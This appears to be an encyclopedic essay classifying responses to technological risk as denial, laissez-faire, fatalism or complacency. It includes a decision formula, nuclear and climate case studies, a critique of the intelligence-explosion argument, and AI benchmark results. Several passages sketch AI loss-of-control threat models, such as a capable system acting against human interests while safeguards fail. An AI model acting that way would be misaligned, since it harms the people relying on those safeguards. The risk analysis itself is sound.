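# Denial, laissez-faire, fatalism and imprudent complacency as responses to technological risk

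## The four stances and what each rejects

Technological risk is the possibility that a technology causes serious harm, by accident, misuse or loss of control. Scientists and others have warned of such harm from nuclear weapons, particle colliders, fossil fuels and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. Some of those warnings were sound and others were groundless. People who hear a warning and do nothing usually believe that the danger is unreal, that others will deal with it, that nothing can be done, or that the danger is smaller or further off than claimed. These attitudes can be called, respectively, denial, laissez-faire, fatalism and imprudent complacency. Each can be a mistake, but each also resembles a justified position that leads to the same inaction, and an onlooker may struggle to tell the two apart.

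In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell warned that AI might prove the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, that its long-term effects depend on whether anyone can control it at all, and that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the problem. The historian Michael Bess reprints their statement in *Planet in Peril* (2022). People who read it might still do nothing, for any of four reasons. Someone in denial thinks such machines belong in science fiction, a response that Hawking and Russell expected and said might be our worst mistake in history. Someone who takes the laissez-faire view accepts that the danger is real but assumes that companies or regulators will deal with it in time. A fatalist thinks the technology is coming whatever anybody does, so worrying about it is wasted effort. Someone who is imprudently complacent agrees that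 the matter is serious and expects it to need attention one day, but gives it none this decade.

An argument that would persuade one of them won't persuade another. Proof that the danger exists might change the lawyer's mind but not the engineer's, because the engineer already accepts that it exists.

### Definitions

*Risk and Culture* (2016) starts from the dictionary definition of risk as exposure to the possibility of loss or injury. The chapter then claims that all risk is perceived risk, because the future exists only in the imagination. That is fair up to a point, since nobody can look up the probability of a disaster that has never happened. But people differ in whether they check what they imagine against calculation and measurement.

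Denial means refusing to accept that a danger exists, whatever the evidence. Someone who doubts the danger for stated reasons that evidence could overturn is a sceptic. Common usage blurs this distinction. Russell, whose list of objections *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) draws on, counts as deniers all who give some reason why the problem can't be real, though he grants that some of the reasons have substance. On the stricter definition, a person who has a substantial reason and would give it up if it proved wrong is not a denier.

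Laissez-faire means leaving a danger to others (markets, experts, governments, later inventors) without checking that they will deal with it. Bess discusses the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who comes close to this by relying on later inventions to remove each danger. Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to end the threat from engineered viruses in the 2020s and strong AI to end the threat from runaway nanotechnology after that, which would leave unfriendly AI as a worse threat still. But he also says that society must give defensive technology its highest priority, so he isn't merely leaving the problem to others.

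Fatalism is inaction based on the belief that no available action would change the outcome. Imprudent complacency is admitting a danger but taking too little care because one underestimates how likely, large or near it is. The word "imprudent" is needed because people also call anyone who seems calm "complacent", even when calm is justified.

Reasoned concern is worry and precaution in proportion to the evidence, adjusted as the evidence changes. Warranted low concern is giving a danger little attention when the evidence supports doing so. Alarmism is the opposite failure, in which people overstate a danger or hold to a warning after the evidence has turned against it. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that did not exist, as distinct from a danger that somebody averted. False alarms don't always come from alarmists, since people can raise them in good faith and withdraw them when they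 learn better.

The atomic bomb project is the clearest case of warranted low concern. In 1942 Edward Teller asked his fellow physicists whether an atomic explosion might set off a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Hans Bethe found it "incredibly unlikely", and Emil Konopinski then showed in detail why it could not happen. By his own account, Bethe gave the matter no thought at the first test, in July 1945. He worried instead that a part he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle. James Conant, one of the project's overseers, watched from a bunker. The flash lasted so much longer than he expected that he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire. The same calculations supported low concern for both men. Bethe's lack of concern was warranted because of Konopinski's work, and would have been just as warranted if Bethe had felt nervous. The definitions classify people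 by the grounds for their level of concern, which their mood doesn't reliably indicate.

Bess reports two later cases of the same kind. The scientists in charge of Europe's Large Hadron Collider asked several successive teams of independent physicists whether it would create a planet-swallowing black hole, and the teams ruled this out. Experts also assessed and dismissed "gray goo", the idea that self-copying nanomachines might convert all the matter on Earth into more of themselves.

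The four labels have no established origin as a set. Bess's introduction discusses many of the same attitudes, including the temptation to dismiss AI as science fiction, the belief that new technology is inevitable, and experts' attitude of "Relax, we've got this covered", but does not sort them under four names. An essay reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation comes closer with its complaint about "denial, mockery, and resignation" in response to superintelligence. Morris (2026), in *VET*, instead sorts talk about AI into hype, doom, denial and normalcy, and *AI Risk Skepticism* has six categories of objection.

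### A rule for deciding whether to act

Five quantities bear on whether a warning deserves action. Let p be the probability of the harm if nobody does more than they are doing now, and L the size of the harm. Let r be the share of the expected loss that our action would remove, s the chance that others would remove it anyway, and C the cost of acting, in the same units as L. Acting is worthwhile when

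p × L × r × (1 − s) > C

The expected loss is p × L, and multiplying it by r gives the part that our action could prevent. With probability s, other people would prevent that part without us, so we also multiply by (1 − s) to count only the cases in which our effort makes a difference.

Bess uses a wager to isolate the first two terms. The prize for winning is a million dollars, and the penalty for losing is death for you and your whole family. You might accept if the odds of losing were one in a trillion, but most people would refuse at one in 20, although the stakes are the same.

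As a worked example of the whole rule, let p = 0.05 (the one in 20 of the wager), L = 1,000, r = 0.2, s = 0.5 and C = 2. The expected loss is 50. Our action could remove 10 of that, but there is an even chance that others would do so anyway, which leaves a benefit of 5. This exceeds the cost of 2, so acting is worthwhile. Each of the four people at breakfast changes only one of these values. The break-even value in the table is where benefit equals cost.

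| Stance | Value changed | Benefit of acting (cost: 2) | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | p from 0.05 to 0 | 0 | p = 0.02 |
| Imprudent complacency | p from 0.05 to 0.01 | 1 | p = 0.02 |
| Fatalism | r from 0.2 to 0.01 | 0.25 | r = 0.08 |
| Laissez-faire | s from 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.5 | s = 0.8 |

Each of these changes alone reverses the decision. Complacency about size has the same effect as complacency about likelihood, because reducing L from 1,000 to 200 also makes the benefit 1.

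The break-even values also show how much room the example leaves for honest disagreement. Someone who thinks the probability is half as large, 0.025, should still act, since the benefit is 2.5. Relying on others is justified only if one is more than 80 per cent confident in them. But small differences in the estimates add up. Suppose a person puts p at 0.03, r at 0.15 and s at 0.6. None of these estimates is extreme, and none would reverse the decision alone (the benefits would be 3, 3.75 and 4), but together they reduce the benefit to 1.8, and the person stays at home.

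Real arguments often focus on one term. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the think tank CSIS, calls the claim that AI threatens human existence "nonsense with no basis in fact" and cites earlier panics that came to nothing, including a magazine's 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine. A run of failed warnings is a reason to lower p, but it can't justify the near-zero value that "no basis in fact" implies.

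A person can also estimate the probability of a disaster sensibly but forget to multiply it by how bad the disaster would be. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* discusses news coverage that treated early worry about the coronavirus as panic. It argues that even if the risk of a devastating pandemic was only 10 per cent, that 10 per cent should have been the headline.

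*Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, asks why anyone would try to make artificial superintelligence if it would kill them too. The cynic's answer it offers is that they assume somebody else will build it if they don't, which implies an r near zero. Bess finds the same argument behind failed efforts to regulate fossil fuels, nuclear technology, synthetic biology and AI. Whether it is fatalism depends on whose action r describes. One engineer who resigns may remove almost none of the danger, and then an r near zero is accurate. It is a much stronger claim about a government, or about all the builders stopping together. Bess uses the supersonic airliner to argue against the general idea that every feasible technology is inevitable. Engineers built it, but it cost airlines far too much to run, and today's passengers fly no faster than those of the 1960s.

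Confidence that others will act can be equally unsupported, or it can rest on an argument. *AI risk and the rational voter* describes a common reaction to talk of AI risk, which is disbelief that anyone would let it happen. This reaction puts s near one simply by assuming that people would see the danger and act. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* also arrives at a high s, but it argues against "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" and concludes that substantial regulation will probably come by default. It therefore recommends working to make the regulation thoughtful and well-targeted, since bringing it about needs less help. A high s for one action is a reason to look for another where s is lower, and not necessarily a reason to do nothing.

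### When a stance is an error

The arithmetic allows for a low p, and Bethe was right to put p at practically nothing. *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that people can and should stay in control of AI as a tool, and that this doesn't require drastic policy intervention. A reader may find the argument weak, but it describes present AI and predicts its future, and events could count against both the description and the prediction. Someone who accepts the argument but would let such events change their mind is not in denial.

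A stance is therefore an error only when the person has set its value without good grounds, regardless of the outcome. Someone in 1945 who dismissed the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, without knowing of any calculation, would have been right by luck. Someone who worried about it before Konopinski's work was finished would have been reasonable. The same standard applies to the alarmist, who sets p or L too high or leaves them there after the evidence has changed.

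The value of p that people state may not be what moves them. Grace (2021), summarising a view of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes people who fail to act because others might judge them for showing fear, but who tell themselves they are uncertain about the facts. If so, someone who says "we just don't know" may sound modest but never have tried to estimate p. Grace doubts that the effect is total, since there is plenty of concern and action in the world, and they don't look wholly uncalibrated. Even a partial effect, though, means that sorting people into stances takes evidence about what would change their minds, in addition to the reason they give first.

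### "It's a century away"

The definitions are hardest to apply at the border between denial and complacency. Someone might say that dangerous AI is a hundred years away. Any probability p covers a period of time, and this person's p for the next twenty years is about zero. Over that period, the calculation gives the same result as it does for someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, so it is unclear whether this view counts as denial.

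Someone who says the danger is a century away is not in denial, provided they grant that it would call for action at some point. They disagree only about how near it is, and their low concern is warranted if they have good grounds for that estimate and imprudently complacent if they don't. Most people can be classified by asking them what date or event would be the time to start acting. Someone who has an answer has admitted the danger. But if they keep placing the danger a hundred years off however much the evidence changes, the admission is empty and their stance is better described as denial.

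The distinction helps in choosing what evidence to offer. A denier needs evidence that the harm can happen. Someone who says it is a century away already accepts that and needs evidence about dates, and perhaps about lead times, because a safeguard that takes eighty years to build would have to be started within twenty years even on that timeline.

Writers on climate change have drawn the line between denial and complacency elsewhere. Hoexter (2016), in *A Pocket Handbook of Soft Climate Denial*, applies "soft denial" to people who accept that climate change is real and threatening but embrace remedies far too small for it. Most of them are complacent by the definitions above, since they admit the danger. The label fits less well for those who, as Hoexter says, may even be panicked. Their mistake is to expect a large r from a small measure, not to underestimate p or L. *Looking up at the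 dam* describes complacency more directly. Its author had been content to know that political leaders accepted the reality of climate change, until a conversation with Chinese experts raised the question of how well those leaders understood the size of the risk.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats L as a number that everybody could agree on with enough information, but some disagreements are about what counts as a loss. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps opinions about AI risk as chains of reasoning. In one chain, extinction caused by AI is less bad than extinction caused by a biological disaster, because the biological disaster kills everything on Earth and nothing more meaningful could arise there in the time left. A person who reasons like this may have the same p as everyone else, and no measurement will settle their disagreement about L.

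Very large values of L cause a different problem. If L is the loss of all humanity, or of every future generation, almost any p above zero makes the left side exceed the cost, so a speculative scenario with a made-up probability can take priority over a well-understood danger. Bess advises a special kind of caution when the odds are nearer to one in a hundred than one in a trillion. That is sensible, but those odds are ten orders of magnitude apart, and between them the rule is only as reliable as the estimate of p.

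C is harder to estimate than a single figure suggests. *Doomsday not coming*, on the psychologist Steven Pinker's website, argues that false alarms about catastrophe can themselves be catastrophic. Its examples are the Iraq war of 2003 and the "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, a myth that set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. Alarm may also discourage people. In a passage quoted in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Pinker cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought that our way of life would probably end within a century also agreed that we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love, though the survey doesn't establish that one opinion produced the other. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, want assessments to include "response risk", the danger that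 comes from the response itself, along with any side benefits. All of this belongs in C, though people who warn of a danger are tempted to leave it out.

The rule also doesn't record who bears the losses. An action can pass the test when the losses fall on one group and the benefits go to another. People in the first group may reject the action even if they have judged every value correctly, so it would be wrong to call them complacent. Cole and Withey (1981) reviewed psychological and political research on how people perceive risks and benefits, and doubted that anyone could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold of risk.

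Last, the rule compares acting now with never acting, but we can usually also wait and learn. In the worked example, acting now is worth 5 − 2 = 3. Suppose that a year's delay would reveal for certain whether the harm is coming, and that the harm cannot strike during that year. In 19 cases out of 20 it is not coming, and we save the cost of acting. In the remaining case, action brings a benefit of 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 100 for a cost of 2. Waiting is then worth 0.05 × 98 = 4.9, which is more than 3. But a technology tends to become harder to change as more people come to depend on it. If the delay cuts r from 0.2 to 0.1, waiting is worth only 2.4 and acting at once is better. The two choices are equally good when the later r is about 0.12, so someone who says "let's wait and see" is making a claim about how much control will be left in a year, and can owe reasons for it like anyone else.

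## Denial that the danger exists

Someone in denial about a technology sets p, the probability of harm, at or near zero and keeps it there regardless of the evidence. Sociologists use the word more broadly. *States of Denial* (Cohen, 2001) is mostly about how people respond to news of torture and massacre, but the three forms of denial Cohen distinguishes also appear in arguments about technology.

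In literal denial, people assert that something did not happen or is not true. Lee Raymond, then head of the oil company Exxon, told a conference in Beijing in 1997 that the earth was cooler than 20 years before, although thermometer records showed that it had warmed. In interpretive denial, people accept the raw facts but give them another meaning. *Climate Denial as Alienation* (2024) gives the example of Mo Brooks, an American congressman who accepted in 2018 that the sea was rising but suggested that falling rocks could be the cause. In implicatory denial, people accept the facts and their usual meaning but not what follows from them. The sociologist Kari Norgaard, who built on Cohen's work in *Living in Denial* (2011), spent a winter in a Norwegian town where the snow came late and the ski slopes needed artificial snow. The residents knew about climate change but hardly talked about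 it and carried on as before.

Cohen's examples of implicatory denial include "What can an ordinary person do?" and "Someone else will deal with it." By the definitions used here, the first expresses fatalism and the second laissez-faire. Cohen grants that such remarks can be perfectly justified, since trying to stop a mugging might be stupid. Denial in the narrower sense covers literal denial, and interpretive denial when it reinterprets the facts so that no danger remains.

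Stretching the word "denial" further makes it less useful. *Climate Denial as Alienation* counts as denial any plan that doesn't aim for net-zero emissions within two or three decades, including carbon pricing and the proposals of the economist William Nordhaus. But Nordhaus has spent much of his career estimating the damage from warming. If his estimates are far too low, as his critics say, he is complacent rather than in denial.

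Cohen notices a paradox in accusations of denial. Calling the statement "I didn't know" a denial assumes that the speaker did know, which is very hard to prove. It is easier to ask people what would change their minds and then watch what they do when it happens.

### Scepticism about an intelligence explosion

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts the singularity hypothesis, the claim that AI systems able to improve themselves would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. The best-known argument that AI could wipe out humanity starts from this claim. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) concedes several points for the sake of argument, including that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes how fast their intelligence would grow after that.

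The hypothesis requires extraordinarily fast growth. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take 20. Most supporters therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and the quantity approaches infinity at a finite date. Thorstad thinks this claim needs unusually strong evidence, because rapid growth tends to flatten out. A famous model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion.

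He gives several reasons to expect AI to slow down too. Good ideas become harder to find. Regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. A single slow step can also hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of the process can be sped up without limit but the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole gets at most ten times faster. Chips are approaching physical limits, since the transistors in the best ones are only about ten atoms across. And intelligence seems to increase less than proportionately with computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

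Much of his dispute with the philosopher Nick Bostrom is about one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort each unit of improvement takes. Suppose the system does its own design work, so optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, then dI/dt = kI and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, then dI/dt = kI². If intelligence starts at I₀, the solution to this second equation is I = I₀/(1 − kI₀t), which reaches infinity at t = 1/(kI₀).

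Bostrom defended the falling value for recalcitrance by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. The chip industry kept up its doublings from 1971 to 2014 only by adding large amounts of labour and capital, while the productivity of its research fell eighteen-fold. On those figures, recalcitrance has been rising. Thorstad is also unpersuaded by the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that the gap in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between producing a computer and producing nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very start of the field, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made.

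Supporters of the hypothesis reply that progress can speed up even as ideas become harder to find. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in capability when total research effort doubles, and suppose that AI systems do all the research. If r = 2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as much new effort as the one before, but the AI researchers now work twice as fast, so it takes only about 0.7 times as long. If r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much effort and twice as long. Progress speeds up when r is above 1, but diminishing returns can occur whether r is above or below 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past software progress that the feedback could well outweigh the diminishing returns. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks still applies, though, because AI research also needs chips, and chip production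 can't double as fast as software capability can.

His evidence about computing power also depends on the choice of unit. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains, including in Elo rating, the score that ranks chess and Go players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. It is unclear whether that counts as exponential growth in intelligence, and this uncertainty is a problem for both sides.

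These replies weaken Thorstad's case without refuting it. He is a sceptic because he states the premises he relies on, and evidence could count against them. A measured r well above 1, for instance, ought to shift his view. He overreaches when he writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", since his arguments support little more than low confidence in it. He also accepts that some arguments for catastrophe from AI don't need an intelligence explosion, although he thinks their proponents must work harder to show that less powerful systems could destroy humanity.

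### Why people reject evidence of danger

Psychologists often explain denial as motivated reasoning, in which people believe something because it protects a conviction or their good opinion of themselves. The motive may have little to do with the danger. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people reject evidence of a problem when they dislike the remedy usually proposed for it.

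Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. They then evaluated either government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, or a free-market remedy, such as innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 55 per cent of those who saw the free-market remedy believed temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw regulation. The remedy made no difference to Democrats. Another experiment reversed the politics by using violent home break-ins as the problem. When the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

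The difference of 33 percentage points is large, but the experiment was small. Each sample had fewer than 200 people, only some of them Republicans. If there were 40 Republicans in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 points either way.

Participants may also appear solution-averse because they distrust the source of a warning, which is a more charitable explanation than motivated reasoning. Suppose you think a claim of danger is as likely to be true as false, and you expect the source to report a real danger nine times out of ten and to raise a false alarm one time in ten when there is none. After hearing the claim, you should be 90 per cent confident in it. If the source then recommends a tax that you suspect it wanted all along, and you raise its false-alarm rate to six in ten, your confidence should fall to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent.

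Surveys can't settle the direction of cause and effect. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that among 433 Republicans, belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policy, but they acknowledge that opposition to the policy might reduce belief, as Campbell and Kay would predict.

A much larger experiment found no evidence of motivated reasoning. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, had their design accepted before they collected data from 4,000 American adults. Some participants could take $20 away from a climate donation and keep it, while others could only divide $20 between two climate charities. Everyone in this part of the study then guessed how many of 100 climate scientists doubted that humans were the main cause of warming, and was paid for accuracy. If people deny a problem to excuse their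 own selfishness, those who could take the money should have guessed higher. About 41 per cent of them took it, but the average guess among all who had the chance was 33.3, against 35.6 in the other group, a small and statistically insignificant difference in the opposite direction. The confidence interval allows for an effect of less than one scientist in the predicted direction.

In another part of the experiment, about half of the people chose a video that played down climate change, whether or not they had the chance to take the money.

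The two experiments test different motives, so the null result doesn't refute Campbell and Kay. A $20 incentive may be too weak to change an opinion someone has held for years, and guessing what scientists think isn't the same as saying what you believe. But the study that found no effect was larger and better protected, which should make us slower to assume that anyone who rejects a warning is engaged in motivated reasoning. Campbell and Kay's design would transfer easily to AI. Researchers could describe the same danger to all participants and vary whether the remedy is a government licence or private investment in safety research.

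Fear of death is a popular explanation with weaker support. According to terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s, reminders of death make people cling to the beliefs that give their lives meaning. In a 1994 experiment, American students who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. *Two Decades of Terror Management Theory* (Burke, Martens and Faucher, 2010) pooled 277 experiments and found a moderate effect. In *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022), 21 laboratories repeated the 1994 experiment and found practically no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised the laboratory. Defenders of the theory replied that many laboratories had tested fewer people than planned. The dispute continues, but journals' preference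 for positive results probably inflated the 2010 estimate.

Even if the effect is real, it would not by itself explain denial of technological danger. People who cling to their beliefs might dismiss a warning of extinction, but someone who finds meaning in a cause might cling to the warning instead.

In *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) expected to find denial, but most participants admitted that AI posed risks to privacy and jobs. They felt unable to do anything about these risks, and one asked, "Why expend the effort?" The researchers interviewed a convenience sample of 13 people from fields such as finance, technology and public administration. Each participant read about one of three invented crises, involving a discriminatory algorithm, a leak of personal data or a blackout, and later read a related newspaper headline. They rated eight statements about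 AI at the start and after each text.

Participants' average agreement that AI is good for humanity fell from 4.67 out of 10 to 3.33 after the scenario, and their support for stricter regulation rose from 8.25 to 9.42. But every scenario was bad news and there was no control group, so participants may have been giving the answers they thought the interviewers wanted. They were also worried from the start, when their average agreement that AI presents significant risks to privacy was 7.92. A strict correction for testing eight statements would require a p-value below about 0.006, and of the four changes the researchers report as significant, only the one about humanity meets that threshold.

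Thirteen interviews can't show that denial is rare. If a random sample of 13 people included no one in denial, the share of deniers in the population could be as high as about 20 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The interviews are better evidence that a person can look indifferent while admitting the danger, because a few cases are enough to show that.

### Organised doubt

This psychology is not needed to explain an organisation that spreads doubt because the doubt is useful to it. The people who write its advertisements may or may not believe them. Cohen thinks most official denials are simply calculated, so they seldom raise subtle questions about self-deception.

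ExxonMobil is the best-documented case in energy. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared 187 documents from 1977 to 2014. Eighty-three per cent of the peer-reviewed papers by company scientists and 80 per cent of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12 per cent of the company's advertorials (paid advertisements in the style of newspaper opinion pieces) did so, while 81 per cent expressed doubt.

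Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, checked the forecasts that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the method of comparison, 63 to 83 per cent of the forecasts accurately predicted later warming. On average, they predicted about 0.2°C of warming per decade, much the same as the forecasts of independent scientists.

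ExxonMobil accused the researchers of choosing documents to suit their conclusion. A more specific objection is that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. Many of the early advertisements were Mobil's, while most of the internal documents were Exxon's, so the original comparison was partly between two different companies. Supran and Oreskes later analyzed the companies separately and still concluded that each had misled the public. The objection doesn't apply to Raymond's speech in Beijing, because he was speaking for Exxon, whose own scientists had been forecasting warming since the 1970s.

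The damaging evidence is that the company paid for public statements that conflicted with what it said in private. A financial motive alone would have proved much less. Oil companies had a reason to doubt climate science whether or not it was sound, so an honest sceptic on their payroll would have looked just as suspicious.

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018) that AI companies could one day use doubt about superintelligence the way earlier campaigns used doubt about tobacco, industrial chemicals and global warming. He thought that the existing doubts were mostly part of an honest debate, but that companies might come to have a strong profit motive for playing down the danger and avoiding regulation. He expected such a campaign to work well, because the subject is so uncertain that nobody can quickly prove a doubter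 wrong, and because there are plenty of sincere doubters to quote. A campaign could use Thorstad's paper, for example, without his involvement.

Some of what Baum feared has happened since. In 2023 Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that called the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity a category error. Two years later his firm helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI and started with more than $100 million. But there is no sign that Andreessen privately believes otherwise, and the group campaigns mainly on the costs of regulation.

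Unlike Raymond, the heads of the leading laboratories OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have publicly acknowledged the danger. In 2023 they signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some critics suspect them of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products or to obtain rules that would burden smaller competitors. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of an AI company's private and public estimates like the one for ExxonMobil, so there is evidence of motive and lobbying, but not yet of organised doubt in the full sense.

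### Was Rutherford in denial?

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read about the speech in *The Times* and was irritated. By his own account, he then realized that a nuclear reaction would keep itself going if an element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1942 he saw the first man-made nuclear chain reaction in Chicago.

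Stuart Russell tells this story as a warning to people who are sure that superintelligent machines are impossible. The warning about certainty is fair, but Rutherford had a reason for what he said. His colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with protons the year before. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, while the proton brought in half a million or less. But nearly all of the protons missed. At the higher voltages they used, roughly one in a hundred million split a nucleus. At that rate, the experimenters put in about three million times as much energy as they got out.

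Rutherford was therefore right about the method he was considering, but wrong to rule out every other method. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's own laboratory in 1932, and the nucleus doesn't repel neutrons because they have no electric charge. This should have left some room for doubt, although nobody in 1933 knew of an element that would multiply neutrons. Szilard spent years looking for one without success, and in December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty suggesting that it withdraw the patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence in Berlin that uranium splits.

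Rutherford died in 1937, before fission was discovered, so we can't know how he would have responded to it. He may have been less closed-minded than his speech suggests. *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine"* (Jenkin, 2011) describes how he privately advised Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, to keep an eye on nuclear research because it might one day matter to the country's defence. On this evidence, he was a sceptic who overstated his case in public, and calling him a denier relies mostly on hindsight.

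Szilard was also reasonable, and he didn't need to think Rutherford's estimate was badly wrong. A patent cost him little, while a bomb in German hands could have done enormous harm. When the possible loss is that large and the precaution costs that little, acting makes sense even if the loss is unlikely.

### Claims that machines could not do it

Some doubters of AI have made similar claims about what is possible that failed faster than Rutherford's. Epoch AI, a research institute, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had looked at some of the problems, expected them to resist AI for several years at least. Epoch added a still harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025, and the best model then solved about 5 per cent of it. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra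 scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath as a whole, Epoch corrected the problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 to 43. But these changes can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer, a score of 5 per cent would have meant solving only about 9 per cent of the rest. Tao's forecast was wrong, but it was a sceptic's forecast, because everyone could see what result would refute it.

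The results from ARC-AGI-3 are harder to interpret. The test puts a player into unfamiliar games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent, which was good support for the belief that machines couldn't learn a truly new task. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives two scores for that model from the same day in September. It scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models and is the one to use for comparisons. It scored 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter set-up, which let it use OpenAI's own tools for managing what it keeps in view during a long task.

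Either score refutes the claim that machines can't do this at all. Someone who claimed only that a model without special software couldn't match people could correctly cite the 62.7 per cent. But anyone who adopts that narrower claim only after the broader one has been refuted should be able to say what score on the Standard set-up would settle it.

Refuting a claim that AI lacks some capability doesn't by itself establish danger. For AI to cause a catastrophe through loss of control, somebody has to build a capable enough system, the system has to act against human interests, and the safeguards have to fail. Let a be the probability that somebody builds such a system, and q the probability that the other two conditions follow once it exists, so that the probability of catastrophe is p = a × q. Suppose that benchmark results raise a from 0.2 to 0.9. Someone who puts q at 0.05 should raise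 p from 0.01 to 0.045. This crosses the break-even value of 0.02 from the earlier worked example, so acting is now worthwhile. Someone who puts q at 0.01 should raise p from 0.002 to 0.009, which is still below 0.02, and so has no reason to act on those figures.

Both people have to multiply p by 4.5, and refusing would be a sign of denial. Whether they should then act depends on q, and mathematics problems and puzzle games provide little evidence about q. Watching what capable systems do with real access to computers and money would provide better evidence, as would trying to get past the safeguards around those systems.

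## Laissez-faire, or trust that others will solve it

Most people are right to leave most dangers to others. Airline passengers don't inspect the engines, and they would learn nothing useful if they did. In the earlier rule, s is the chance that others will remove the danger without one's help. Passengers put s close to one, and accident statistics justify that estimate. Trust becomes laissez-faire when people set s that high without knowing who those others are or whether they are working to remove the danger.

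### Whom people trust

"Someone will sort it out" can refer to several different parties, and each would have to sort it out in its own way.

A company whose product hurts its customers loses business if they notice and can go elsewhere. Markets work less well when the harm falls on strangers or exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $10 million. Disclosing the risk doesn't close that gap. Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in late 2026, and almost a third of its filing dealt with risks, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Investors can use the filing to decide what the shares are worth to them, but that value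 leaves out any damage the company could never pay for.

Regulators can compel a company to act, but they often depend on it for the facts. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The American aviation regulator had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees, so passengers who trusted the regulator were largely trusting Boeing's engineers. Engineers usually know a technology better than anyone else, but they work to their employer's deadlines. AI developers have sometimes paused training voluntarily, and they can resume it when they like.

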